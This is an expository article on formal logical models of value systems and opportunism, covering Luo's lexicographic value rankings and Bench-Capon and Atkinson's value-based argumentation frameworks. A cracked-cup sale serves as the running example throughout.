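# Formal models of value systems and of opportunistic behaviour

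## Values, preferences and the basic terms of the models

A value system is a set of values, such as honesty, wealth or security, ordered by importance. Opportunism is behaviour in which one party gains at another's expense by using knowledge the other lacks. The economist Oliver Williamson defined it as "self-interest seeking with guile". Economists, logicians and computer scientists have built formal models of both, some to explain how people and firms behave, others to design systems in which software agents cannot profit from cheating one another. The two subjects are connected because a party's values can serve as the standard for judging whether it has gained or lost.

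In *A Formal Model of Opportunism Based on Situation Calculus*, Luo, Dignum and Meyer describe a seller who knows that a cup has a crack in the bottom and makes a rule that nobody may return it. The buyer likes the look of the cup, pays for it, fills it with water and is disappointed. Luo (2018), in *A Formal Account of Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems*, uses the same example without the rule about returns. In both versions, the seller could instead keep the cup. Neither version gives a price, so this section assumes ten euros.

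### What counts as a value

Most of the later modelling draws on accounts of value by two psychologists, Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz. In a 1973 definition quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Values*, Rokeach described a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving, or some condition of life, is preferable to its opposite. He described a value system as a lasting organization of such beliefs "along a continuum of relative importance". Schwartz (1994) kept most of this in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, which defines values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance", that guide the life of a person or a group. Largely because values must apply across situations, security and independence count as values on this account, while thirst and a preference for blue ties do not.

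*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) compares ten definitions of value. The theorists disagree about whether a value is a belief, a conception, a principle or a conviction, but they largely agree that it guides conduct by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable for individuals or groups. Modellers can work without resolving this disagreement, as Osman and d'Inverno do.

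The harder step is turning an abstract word into a condition that can be checked by a computer or in a proof. One example is fairness in an online community whose members help one another. In one community, fairness might mean that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. That definition fails in a community set up to support old people, who mostly ask and seldom volunteer, so there fairness has to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. When a formal model represents a value as a sentence that is true or false of the world, someone has already chosen what the value means in that setting.

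Philosophers also distinguish what is good for its own sake from what is good for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the distinction by asking why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that it is good that their needs be satisfied, which may in turn be good because it pleases them. Eventually the answer has to be that something "just is" good, and that thing has intrinsic value. Money is the stock example of something that is good for what it leads to, and the encyclopedia's *Value Theory* (2008) is among the works that use it.

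Both parties to the sale want something as a means to an end. The seller wants ten euros for what the money will buy, and the buyer wants a watertight cup to drink from. People stop caring about a means when it no longer serves their end, so a buyer who wants an ornament for a shelf has no reason to mind a leak. This matters when listing an agent's values, because a list with both "wealth" and the comforts that wealth buys may count the same good twice, which seriously distorts the total in any model that adds scores together.

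Rokeach's school also uses the term "instrumental values", but in a different sense. Charles Hollen, working within Rokeach's framework, applies it to beliefs about how one ought to behave and contrasts them with "terminal values", the end-states worth attaining. Honesty is an instrumental value in this sense, even though a person may prize it for its own sake.

### Goals, preferences and utilities

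A value differs from an ordinary goal in that it is not tied to one occasion. "Sell this cup by Saturday for ten euros" is a goal because it names an object and a time and is finished once the seller has the money, whereas no sale finishes the pursuit of wealth, which is a value. Luo draws the same contrast between earning 1,000 euros next month and honesty. The psychologist Kurt Lewin had put it more sharply in a passage that Osman and d'Inverno reprint, where he says that a person does not try to reach fairness but is guided by it. The word "goal" is not enough to separate the two, since Schwartz himself calls values goals.

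A preference compares states of the world without recording the reason for the comparison. The seller prefers the state after the sale to the state before it. A second seller may prefer to keep the cracked cup, either because they care about honesty or because they care only about money and worry that word will get round the market. Both motives produce the same preference today, but they lead to different preferences when the customer is a tourist who will never be back. This is a good part of the reason people model values, even though preferences would be simpler.

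A utility is a number attached to an outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The first seller might assign 10 to selling and 0 to keeping, though 1 and 0 would record the same preference. One reason Luo gives for working with value systems is that not everything can be evaluated with numbers. This is more an assertion than an argument, and in the earlier model by Luo and colleagues, each agent gave each situation a real number for each value. A utility can summarize how well an outcome meets an agent's values, so values and utilities are not strictly rivals. The dispute is over what the summary adds or loses.

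### Values that mention their holder

Some values refer to the person who holds them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2005) describes Thomas Nagel's test for reasons, under which a reason is agent-relative if its general statement has to refer back to the agent, and agent-neutral otherwise. Suppose I have reason to phone a friend because the call will make someone happy. That reason is agent-neutral, since calling a stranger would do as well if it produced as much happiness. If it matters that the happy person is *my* friend, the reason is agent-relative. Derek Parfit, who coined the two terms, said that an agent-neutral theory gives everybody the same aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different ones. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives the example that I must care for my family and you for yours.

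The test also applies to values. "Nobody goes thirsty" is agent-neutral and "I do not go thirsty" is agent-relative. Two people who both hold the second value may fight over a glass of water, even though they describe their value in the same words.

The same thing happens with the cup. Luo remarks that both parties pursue economic value, yet the sale helps one and hurts the other. Suppose their common value is "I hold ten euros, or goods worth ten euros", counting only the cup and the money. In the models, an action promotes a value if the value is false before the action and true after it, and demotes the value in the reverse case. The seller starts with a cracked cup, worth nothing, and ends with ten euros, so the sale promotes the seller's value. The buyer starts with ten euros and ends with the cracked cup, so the sale demotes the buyer's value.

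In Luo's own treatment, the buyer judges by whether the cup is of good quality. But the crack was there before the sale, so "the cup is of good quality" is false both before and after it, and the sale demotes nothing under Luo's definition, given above. The value has to concern what the buyer holds, since the cup's condition never changes.

Two agents who hold the same agent-neutral values (values that do not refer to their holder), rank them the same way and compare states by the same rule will agree about every change in the world, because they apply the same standard to the same facts. A change can be better by one agent's values and worse by the other's only if the agents differ in their values, their ranking or their way of comparing, or if they hold a value that refers to its holder.

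Philosophers disagree about whether agent-relative value exists, that is, whether an outcome can really be better relative to Franz and worse relative to Jens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the matter highly controversial. The models assume only the weaker claim that people hold values that refer to the person holding them, which hardly anyone denies.

Whether an agent is self-interested depends on the content of its values. Suppose two sellers each sell cracked cups. The first ranks "I have money" above "the buyer gets a sound cup". The second ranks "the children's hospital has money" above "the buyer gets a sound cup", and gives the hospital every cent. The two orderings have the same structure and lead to the same sale, so only the content of the ranked items shows that the first seller is self-interested and the second is not.

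The content of an agent's values determines whether any of them is self-regarding, but whether such a value prevails depends on how the agent ranks it against the others. For example, a seller who wants money but ranks honesty higher will tell the buyer about the crack. An agent-relative value need not be selfish. The value "my children are fed" refers to its holder, but a parent may go hungry to satisfy it.

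Schwartz also classifies values by content, sorting them into ten types according to the motive behind them. The scheme contrasts "self-enhancement", the pursuit of one's own success and dominance over others, with "self-transcendence", concern for other people's welfare. Wealth is an example of the first and honesty of the second, so the seller's temptation lies along one of the scheme's two main axes. Schwartz (2022) adds that security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) are mixed types, which mainly concern the interests of others but also govern how people pursue their own.

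### States, orders and what an agent knows

A state is a way the world can be. In one state the seller has the cracked cup and the buyer has the money; in another the buyer has the cup and the seller has the money. An action takes the world from one state to the next, and this step is called a transition. Luo assumes that each action has only one possible result in a given state, so "sell" leads to exactly one new state. Keeping the cup can also count as an action that leaves the state unchanged.

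The models rank both values and states. A strict total order is a ranking without ties in which any two items can be compared. For example, if wealth ranks above honesty and honesty above security, then wealth ranks above security. In a partial order, some pairs may not be comparable. Deriving an order of states from an order of values also requires a rule, for instance that two states are ranked by the most important value on which they differ.

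People's values may not form a strict total order, and the survey method partly determines whether they appear to. Cheng (2010) notes in *Developing a meta-inventory of human values* that Rokeach's survey had respondents rank their values. A ranking without ties is always a strict total order. Schwartz has respondents rate each value separately, partly because they may consider two values equally important, which creates a tie, and partly because they may be unable to compare a pair such as health and social order, which leaves a gap in the order.

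Leaving two options uncompared is different from ranking them as equal. Luo and colleagues imagine someone who prefers red to white but has no preference between red and blue, or between blue and white. If "no preference" meant a tie, red would equal blue and blue would equal white, so red would equal white, which contradicts the person's preference for red. The pairs must therefore be uncompared. As a result, neither a change from red to blue nor a change from blue to white matters to this person, but the two changes together leave the person worse off.

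The last basic term is knowledge, which is usually formalized with possible-state models that go back to the logician Saul Kripke. In these models, an agent knows something if it is true in every state that the agent cannot rule out. Agents never rule out the actual state, so they cannot know anything false. The models are idealized, since they also make agents know every logical consequence of what they know.

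Two starting states matter at the market stall, one with a cracked cup and one with a sound cup. They look the same to the buyer.

```
cracked, unsold  <-- buyer cannot tell apart -->  sound, unsold
       |                                                |
     sell                                             sell
       |                                                |
       v                                                v
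 cracked, sold                                     sound, sold
```

The actual state is at top left. The seller can rule out the state at top right, so "the cup is cracked" is true in every state the seller still considers possible, and the seller knows it. The buyer considers both states possible. "The cup is cracked" is true in only one of them, so the buyer does not know whether it is cracked. The table shows what happens to the value "I hold ten euros, or goods worth ten euros" in each case.

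| Cup | Whose value | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | Seller's | fails | holds |
| Cracked | Buyer's | holds | fails |
| Sound | Seller's | holds | holds |
| Sound | Buyer's | holds | holds |

If the cup is sound, the sale changes nothing by this measure, although in ordinary life both parties would end up a little better off. The value is too coarse to capture that gain. The model would need a value that comes in degrees, or a second value such as "I have something to drink from".

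Someone who buys a cracked cup to drink from loses at the sale, even if they discover the crack only later, when they pour in water. Whether a value holds depends on what is true in the state, so the buyer has still lost even if they leave the cup in its box for ten years. Luo says that a buyer who wants the cup only for decoration will never know about the crack or even care. Only the fact that this buyer doesn't care affects whether they lose by the sale.

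In these models, knowledge asymmetry also requires the seller to know that the buyer does not know about the crack. The diagram meets this requirement because the only unsold state the seller cannot rule out is the one at top left, and in that state the buyer cannot rule out that the cup is sound. Now suppose the buyer picked up the cup while the seller was serving someone else. The seller can no longer rule out a further state, in which the cup is cracked and the buyer has seen the crack. Even if the buyer saw nothing, the asymmetry is gone, because the seller does not know that the buyer is still unaware of the crack.

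The diagram is also the same for a buyer who trusts the seller completely and for one who half suspects a crack and pays anyway, because neither buyer can rule out either state. A model has to include beliefs or probabilities as well as knowledge to distinguish the buyer who is deceived from the one who knowingly takes a risk.

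## Value systems as strict rankings

The simplest formal value system is a list of values in order of importance. *Reasoning about Opportunistic Propensity in Multi-agent Systems*, by Luo, Meyer and Knobbout, gives every agent such a list and derives from it which states the agent prefers and which actions it has reason to take. The model does not need a number for how good an outcome is. Someone who runs an online market and wants to know when a seller will cheat has to guess only what the seller cares about and in what order, which is much easier than guessing how much honesty the seller would give up for a euro. Luo's thesis revises the model in a few important places.

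### Values as formulas

Each value in the model is a formula, a sentence in a logical language that is true or false in each state. The simplest formulas are statements such as "I have money". The language also has "not" (¬), "and" (∧), and operators for knowledge (K) and actions (⟨a⟩). The formula ⟨a⟩φ is true in a state if the agent can do action a there and φ is true afterwards.

With these operators, a modeller can express values unrelated to possessions. The formula Kφ stands for the value of knowing φ. Freedom of choice can be written as ⟨a⟩φ ∧ ⟨b⟩¬φ, which is true when action a would bring about φ and action b would prevent it. Luo and colleagues concede that not every formula makes intuitive sense as a value.

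Because each agent has its own formulas, two agents in this model may mean different things by "fairness". *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes that a whole society shares one interpretation of each value, and that groups within it differ only in how much importance they give to each. This makes rankings easier to compare, but the assumed agreement may not exist.

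A value system is a finite set of these formulas with a strict total order, where u ≺ v means that v is more important than u. Promotion and demotion can now be stated exactly:

```
promoted(v, a)  =  ¬v ∧ ⟨a⟩v     v is false now and true after a
demoted(v, a)   =  v ∧ ⟨a⟩¬v     v is true now and false after a
```

### The most important change

Many actions promote some values and demote others, so the model needs a rule for the overall verdict. It goes by the most important value that changes. To state the rule, number agent i's values from the bottom, so that Vᵢ[0] is the least important, Vᵢ[1] the next, and so on. For any two states s and s′:

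```
highest(i, s, s′)  =  Vᵢ[j], where j is the smallest number such that
                      every value numbered above j has the same
                      truth value in s and in s′

s ≾ s′   if and only if   highest(i, s, s′) is false in s or true in s′
```

The first definition amounts to searching down the list from the top until reaching a value on which the two states differ. If they never differ, the search ends at Vᵢ[0]. The second definition means that agent i finds s′ at least as good as s unless the move from s to s′ loses the value where the search ended. The agent strictly prefers s′ if the move gains that value, and is indifferent only if the two states agree on every value in the list. The rule is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter on which they differ.

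Luo and colleagues illustrate the model with three values, u ≺ v ≺ w, and an agent who starts with only u. One action leads to w alone and another leads to u and v. For example, u could be "I have a free evening", v "my flat is tidy" and w "I have the rent". The first action would then be working an extra shift, and the second would be letting a flatmate clean.

| State | w (rent) | v (tidy flat) | u (free evening) |
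|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | true |
| After the shift | true | false | false |
| After the cleaning | false | true | true |

The shift ranks above the start because the most important difference between them is the rent, which the shift gains. The cleaning also ranks above the start, since it gains a tidy flat and changes nothing else. The shift and the cleaning differ on all three values, and the shift ranks higher because the rent is the most important of them. This holds even though the agent loses a free evening by taking the shift and loses nothing by cleaning.

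The resulting preference is reflexive, total and transitive, the three properties usually required of a preference. It is reflexive, meaning that every state is at least as good as itself, because a state loses nothing when compared with itself. It is total, meaning that the agent can compare any two states, because the same value decides the comparison in both directions and a move cannot lose that value both ways.

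The ranking is also transitive. Suppose s′ is at least as good as s, and s″ is at least as good as s′. If either pair agrees on every value, it follows immediately that s″ is at least as good as s. Otherwise, let x be the most important value on which s and s′ differ, and let y be the most important value on which s′ and s″ differ. Then x is true in s′ and y is false there, so x and y are different values. If y is more important, s and s′ agree on y and everything above it, so y is also the most important difference between s and s″, and it is true in s″. If x is more important, s′ and s″ agree on x and everything above it, so x is the most important difference between s and s″, and it is true in s″. In both cases s″ is better than s.

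The rule predates its use for opportunism. De Jongh and Liu (2006), in *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, took it from optimality theory, a branch of linguistics in which ranked constraints select the best of several candidate forms. Their example is Alice, who is buying a house and cares about cost, quality and neighbourhood, strictly in that order. They proved that reflexivity, totality and transitivity are the only general laws such preferences obey. In the proof, they take any ranking of n options, invent n properties that each belong to exactly one option, and list the properties in the same order as the options. The rule then reproduces the ranking.

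So a strict order of values can represent any total ranking of finitely many states, provided the modeller is free to choose the formulas. Ranking n states usually takes far fewer than n properties. Three yes-or-no properties distinguish eight grades of option, and twenty distinguish more than a million. *A million answers to twenty questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) shows that a consumer who works down a checklist of such properties quickly comes close to maximizing utility.

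The list also records the reasons for the agent's preferences. In De Jongh and Liu's example, Alice wins a million dollars, and quality then matters most to her. A modeller with only her ranking of houses would have to rank them again, but one with her list would just reorder it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), models with one layer for preferences and another for the reasons behind them have become a standard approach.

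*Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* proves that the lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preferences that meets certain natural conditions, similar to those the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for combining voters' rankings. But the theorem is about orderings in general, which makes it less decisive for values that are only true or false. If one value ranks three states A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then a majority of the values favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. True-or-false values cannot produce such a cycle, because each state has a total score and totals are always transitive. Adding up weights is therefore still a serious alternative to the lexicographic rule for values of this kind.

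### Ignoring lesser values or discounting them

Luo considers that rival. Each value gets a weight, for instance its position in the list, and the agent adds the weights of the values an action promotes and subtracts the weights of those it demotes. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the free evening, the tidy flat and the rent, the shift scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the cleaning scores 2. The agent is now indifferent between two actions that the lexicographic rule ranks firmly. (Luo numbers positions from zero. Taken literally, this gives the free evening no weight at all, and the shift wins by 2 to 1.)

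Luo rejects weights because opportunistic agents "ignore (rather than consider less)" the interests of others, which rank lower in their lists. Enough small harms to the buyer might stop a seller who adds up weights, but they would never stop one who ranks money first. The second seller sounds more like an opportunist.

The lexicographic rule still uses lesser values to break ties. Suppose the seller has a sound cup as well as the cracked one and will get ten euros for whichever the buyer takes home. The money is the same either way, so the decision depends on the other values on the list. If "the buyer has a sound cup" is one of them, and nothing above it differs, the seller hands over the sound cup. A seller who ignores the buyer entirely has no such value on the list, and then a weighted sum would ignore the buyer too. Luo's rule differs from a weighted sum in that no quantity of lesser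 values can make up for a more important one.

That is also the usual complaint against lexicographic rules. A buyer who puts cost first would seem bound to choose a much worse house to save one euro. Yes-or-no values reduce this problem considerably. For Alice, the cost of a house is good if it is within her budget, so two affordable houses tie on cost and she compares their quality. The problem remains at the budget limit, where a good house one euro over loses to any affordable house, however bad. How much this matters depends on how sensibly the modeller set the limit, and the logic does not specify where to set it.

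### Values of equal importance

A strict order has no ties, but people sometimes care equally about two things. Luo and colleagues reply that an agent can treat two equally important values as one. The natural way to do this is to join them with "and", so that "my husband is healthy" and "my children are healthy" become "my family is healthy".

The joint value is false if the husband is ill, and it stays false if the children fall ill too. By the definitions, then, while he is ill, the children's illness demotes nothing and their recovery promotes nothing. An agent with only the joint value would be indifferent to whether one or all of them were ill, which is not what caring equally about them means.

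The model can repair this by placing "both are healthy" at the top of the list and "at least one is healthy" below it, where "one" means either the husband or the children. The agent then prefers both being healthy to only one, prefers one to neither, and does not mind which one it is. This is a case of de Jongh and Liu's result that every total ranking can be derived from some list. But "at least one is healthy" is now a separate entry in the value system, though nobody would name it if asked what they value. As the number of equal values grows, the entries look more like technical devices for producing the right ranking than things the agent values.

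Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, replaced the strict order with a ranking that allows ties, and treated values as labels with no underlying formulas. They also moved from single actions to plans, in which one step may promote a value that a later step demotes. They write that no approach to turning a ranking of values into a ranking of plans is ultimately "correct". The same can fairly be said of the earlier rule, which was always presented as one option among several.

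Besides tied values, Luo's thesis also merges values that the agent cannot compare, and the repair for ties does not work for these. The person from the previous section who prefers red to white, but cannot compare blue with either, has a gap in their preferences. A strictly ordered list cannot reproduce this gap, because the rule always yields a total ranking. De Jongh and Liu point out that a partially ordered list would allow gaps, and the resulting preference would still be reflexive and transitive.

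### Choosing without knowing the state

So far the agent has known which state it is in. When it does not, Luo counts an action as available only if it is possible in every state the agent cannot rule out. For example, someone with a phone cannot call a friend whose number they do not know, even though they are physically able to dial it. In the three-value example, the agent cannot tell the actual state from one other state. A third action is possible in the actual state but not in the other, so the agent does not know that it can take that action and does not consider it. Doing nothing is always available.

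Each available action then has a set of possible outcomes, one for each state the agent might be in. Luo assumes that agents neither forget nor learn anything by acting, so an agent that could not tell two states apart before an action cannot tell their outcomes apart afterwards. Taken literally, this means the buyer could fill the cracked cup with water and still not know about the crack. The assumption separates actions that change the world from actions that give the agent information, which the modeller would have to add as a different kind of step.

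One action dominates another if every possible outcome of the first is strictly better than every possible outcome of the second. A rational alternative is an available action that no other available action dominates. In the example, both possible starting states have only u. From either state, the shift leads to w alone and the cleaning leads to u and v. The shift dominates both the cleaning and doing nothing, so it is the only rational alternative.

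The word "strictly" improves on the earlier paper by ensuring that an agent always has at least one rational alternative. Luo and colleagues state that there is always one, but they let one action dominate another if all its outcomes are at least as good. Two actions with equally good outcomes then dominate each other, and both drop out. An agent who can only whistle or do nothing, and who does not care about whistling, would therefore have no rational alternative.

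### A false proposition about rational alternatives

Luo's thesis then incorrectly claims that if doing nothing is not a rational alternative, every rational alternative takes the agent to a state it strictly prefers. This would mean that an agent with an option surely better than doing nothing always promotes its own value by acting rationally.

Suppose a shop offers a customer either a sandwich or an unscratched lottery ticket. Let u be "I have a sandwich" and v be "I have a winning ticket", with v more important than u. The customer starts with neither. The ticket is a loser, but the customer cannot distinguish this state from one in which the ticket is a winner.

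| Action | If the ticket is a loser (actual) | If the ticket is a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | neither | neither |
| Take the sandwich | u | u |
| Take the ticket | neither | v |

Taking the sandwich dominates doing nothing, because having u is better than having neither u nor v in every combination of the two rows. Doing nothing is therefore not a rational alternative. To dominate taking the ticket, an action would have to be better than both of the ticket's possible outcomes, but taking the sandwich and doing nothing are both worse than a winning ticket. So taking the ticket is a rational alternative. In the actual state, it gives the customer neither u nor v, which is what they had before, so it promotes nothing.

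Luo's proof confuses what happens with what might happen. In the proof, doing nothing dominates any action that in fact demotes the agent's value, but dominance depends on every outcome the agent considers possible, so one bad outcome is not enough. For actions that change nothing, the proof relies on the claim that all rational alternatives are equivalent to the agent, but the sandwich and the ticket are both rational alternatives and are not equivalent.

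The earlier paper makes a more cautious claim, that if doing nothing is not a rational alternative, then no rational alternative makes the agent worse off. This is also false. In one counterexample, the customer has a sandwich and can keep it, swap it for a ticket that is sure to win, or swap it for a sealed bag. The bag is empty, but for all the customer knows, it holds a sandwich and a winning ticket. The sure winner dominates keeping the sandwich, so doing nothing is not a rational alternative. It does not dominate the bag, because a winning ticket with a sandwich is better than a winning ticket alone. Taking the bag is therefore a rational alternative, even though it leaves the customer with nothing.

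A weaker claim does hold. If some action dominates doing nothing, then every rational alternative *might* improve the agent's position, as far as the agent knows. Any such alternative must have at least one possible outcome as good as some outcome of the dominating action, or that action would dominate it too. That outcome is better than every state the agent might now be in. If the agent knows exactly which state it is in, each action has only one possible outcome, and Luo's original claim is true. The mistake also does not undermine the definition of opportunism built on this model, because that definition separately requires the agent to know that its action will promote its value.

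### Stricter and looser tests of dominance

The ticket remains a rational choice because dominance is so hard to achieve. The model has no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million ticket is as rational a choice as one with even odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other ways to extend a ranking of single states to sets of them. Under one of these, the second action is better than the first if, for each outcome of the first, the second has some better outcome. By that test the ticket is better than the sandwich, because only the best possible outcome of each action matters.

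Luo's test can also fail to rule out an action that is clearly worse. Suppose a seller does not know whether a customer's payment has arrived, and cares about the payment first and a tidy stall second. Tidying takes no effort and does not affect the payment, so the seller is better off tidying whether or not the payment has arrived. Yet tidying does not dominate doing nothing, because the test compares outcomes from different states, and an untidy stall with the payment is better than a tidy stall without it.

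Luo mentions an alternative test that avoids this by comparing the two actions within each possible state. Tidying then dominates doing nothing. Luo prefers the all-against-all test because of its ties to dominated strategies in game theory, but this argument seems to support the state-by-state test instead. Game theorists ordinarily compare two strategies while holding the other players' choices fixed, which is much closer to comparing actions state by state. The proposition is still false under the state-by-state test, because the ticket is better than the sandwich in one of the two states.

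De Jongh and Liu describe similar choices by three house buyers who use the same list of priorities. All three believe that the first house is cheap and know nothing about the cost of the second. Alice prefers the first house at once, because she believes it has the most important property and does not believe this of the second. Bob has no preference until he hears what the second house costs. Carol has no preference yet either, but she uses the state-by-state comparison. If she learns that the first house is of good quality and the second is of poor quality, she prefers the first, because it is better whatever the second one costs.

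Bob and Carol would have no preference between the sandwich and the ticket, but Alice would take the sandwich. She does not believe that either option gives her a winning ticket, so the options tie on that value and she chooses the one that gives her a sandwich. Of the three methods, only hers always produces a total ranking, and it does so by treating a ticket that might win like one that is sure to lose.

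## Value systems as the priorities of an audience

Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, use rankings of values to explain how people can hear the same arguments, find no errors in them and still disagree. In their work, a value is a reason someone gives for doing something, and a value system is the order of importance a listener uses to decide between such reasons.

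The idea comes from the legal philosopher Chaim Perelman, who held that an argument has to persuade a particular audience. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of a dispute over taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to cut them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would work and that equality and enterprise are both good. They disagree only about which matters more, and no further fact about taxes will settle that.

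The philosopher John Searle argued that perfectly rational people with perfect information would still disagree in this way. Everyone's beliefs have to fit the same world, so a question of fact has a right answer, but actions change the world, and people may reasonably want different changes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, find the same kind of disagreement in court, where dissenting judges also publish their reasons. The US Supreme Court split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018.

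### Attacks that fail

Bench-Capon started from a model that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, in which a dispute consists only of arguments and attacks between them. A set of arguments is a defensible position if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. Dung calls a defensible position a preferred extension if no larger defensible position contains it. When a dispute has only two arguments, and they attack each other, each is a preferred extension by itself, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

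Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework supplies the reason by adding values and audiences:

```
AR        the arguments
attacks   which argument attacks which
V         the values
val       the value that each argument promotes or defends
P         the audiences, each one an ordering of V

A defeats B for audience p  if and only if
    A attacks B, and p does not rank val(B) above val(A)
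```

An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, including when both arguments rest on the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. One can find the arguments an audience accepts by first deleting the attacks that fail, then accepting every argument that is no longer attacked, discarding the arguments these defeat, and repeating the last two steps with whatever is left.

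Suppose the seller with the cracked cup hears three arguments:

- **A (honesty):** Do not sell the cup without mentioning the crack, because that would deceive the buyer.
- **B (wealth):** Sell the cup without mentioning the crack, because it will bring in ten euros.
- **C (wealth):** Throw the cup away, because it takes up room on the stall and will never bring in anything.

A attacks B by opposing the silent sale, and B attacks C by contradicting the claim that the cup will bring in nothing. Bench-Capon uses the same pattern of attacks, with the colours red and blue in place of the values.

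| Audience | A's attack on B | B's attack on C | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty above wealth | succeeds | has no effect, since B is out | A and C |
| Wealth above honesty | fails | succeeds | A and B |

The second audience accepts both A and B. It admits that deceiving the buyer is a reason against the sale, but sells the cup anyway. In Dung's model every attack succeeds, so every audience would accept A and C.

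An audience compares values one attack at a time, so objections from lesser values never add up, just as under Luo's lexicographic rule.

Bench-Capon proves that each audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. In a cycle with several values, at least one argument with the value the audience ranks lowest attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle.

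The proof works only for an audience that ranks all the values in the circle, which Bench-Capon's definition of an audience does not require. If "raise taxes" and "cut taxes" attack each other and the audience has no preference between equality and enterprise, both attacks succeed. The audience then has two preferred extensions, which is the deadlock that values were meant to resolve.

### Agreement without shared priorities

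Sometimes every audience accepts an argument even though another argument attacks it. In a case from the legal philosophy literature, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. He runs to the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is not home, and takes some of her insulin. The first argument is that Hal may do this to save his life. The second attacks the first on the ground that he infringes Carla's property rights. The third, also based on property, attacks the second on the ground that he does not infringe her rights if he compensates her.

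An audience that ranks life above property disregards the attack based on property. For an audience that ranks property above life, the compensation argument defeats that attack. Both audiences conclude that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. The compensation argument becomes only subjectively acceptable once someone argues that Hal need not pay because nobody should die for being poor. This new argument is based on the value of life, so it defeats the compensation argument only for audiences that rank life above property.

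Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, because otherwise people could dismiss an unwelcome fact by caring more about something else. Suppose someone objects that Hal endangers Carla's life. Both this objection and the argument it attacks rest on the value of life, so the objection succeeds for every audience unless something defeats it. If the only answer is that compensation will protect Carla, which is an argument from property, then only people who rank property above life can accept that Hal may save himself. The sensible answer is that Hal checked and Carla has plenty of insulin, and because this is a fact, it defeats the objection for every audience.

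In a persuasion dialogue, whether an argument succeeds depends on how the listener ranks the values involved. Someone trying to talk a money-minded seller out of the silent sale should argue that word will get round the market, rather than appeal to honesty. That argument rests on wealth, so its attack on B succeeds. Finding an argument that persuades everybody is harder because it has to succeed under every possible ranking, and the number of strict orderings rises from two for two values to more than three and a half million for ten.

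### From values to actions

The framework takes as given which value each argument promotes. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, objects that people argue about this too. For example, the VVD, the Dutch party closest to a free-market party, fiercely defended tax relief on mortgage interest, though one would expect such a party to oppose the relief because it pushes up house prices. The VVD apparently defended it because it softens high tax rates on large incomes. Verheij offers a logic in which claims about the value an argument promotes can themselves be attacked.

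Atkinson and Bench-Capon's own way of connecting arguments to values is a template for practical reasoning. In circumstances R, the speaker proposes action A, which leads to new circumstances S. These achieve a goal G, and the goal promotes a value V. For the silent sale, the parts are:

| Part | At the market stall |
|---|---|
| R, circumstances | The cup is cracked and unsold, and the buyer has not noticed the crack |
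| A, action | Sell the cup without mentioning the crack |
| S, new circumstances | The buyer has the cup and the seller has the money |
| G, goal | The seller has ten euros |
| V, value | The seller's wealth |

The goal and the value are separate because the same goal can serve different values. The seller who gives every cent to the children's hospital also wants the ten euros, but for the hospital's sake.

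The conclusion is only provisional. It stands until someone raises a critical question that the speaker cannot answer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen:

| What the question challenges | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| The steps of the argument | (1) Are the circumstances as described? (2) Does the action have the stated consequences? (3) Do these achieve the goal? (4) Does the goal promote the value? |
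| The choice of means | Is there another way to bring about the same (5) consequences, (6) goal or (7) value? |
| Side effects | Does the action also (8) demote the same value, (9) demote another value or (10) promote another value? (11) Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? |
| Possibility | Are the (12) circumstances, (13) action, (14) consequences and (15) goal possible? |
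| The value itself | (16) Is it a legitimate value? |
| Other agents | (17) Could others act so that the result is different? |

Objections about the facts, such as "the buyer has already seen the crack", count with every audience. The objection from honesty, which question 9 produces, counts only with audiences that do not rank wealth above honesty.

The result of the seller's action also depends on the buyer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, therefore extend the scheme to cases where another agent's choice partly determines the effect. Their system is a map of states in which each step is a joint action, made up of one action by every agent. The map gives the starting state, the actions available to each agent, the state each joint action leads to, and the basic facts that hold in each state. A later part of the definition,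 the function δ, labels each step:

```
δ(state before, state after, value)  =  +   the step promotes the value

−   the step demotes it

=   neither
```

At the stall, the labels might be these:

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's wealth | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| says nothing | buys | + | − |
| says nothing | walks away | = | = |
| mentions the crack | buys | + | + |
| mentions the crack | walks away | = | + |

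A program can derive arguments directly from such a table. The first row gives both the argument for the silent sale and the objection from honesty. The second row gives question 17, because the buyer may walk away. The third gives question 7, because an honest sale would also promote wealth.

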